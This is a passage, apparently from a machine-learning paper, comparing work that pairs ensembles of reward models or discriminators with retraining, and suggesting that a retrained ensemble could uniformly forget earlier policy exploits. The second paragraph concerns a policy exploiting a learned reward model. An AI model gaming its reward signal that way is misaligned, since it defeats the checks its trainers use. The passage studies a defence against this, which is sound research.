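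Some work combines ensembles with retraining. Wu, Brade and colleagues used a fixed ensemble for the task and a single retrained discriminator for realism. Adv-RM uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide what to retrain on. Durugkar and colleagues trained an image generator against several discriminators that all kept learning. The language-model experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues each used only one discriminator.

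Retraining a whole ensemble could also make its members more alike. If every member trains on the policy's latest outputs, they may all learn the easiest sign of the latest exploit and forget the same earlier exploits. Giving the members different inputs, or pools of outputs from different periods of training, might prevent this.
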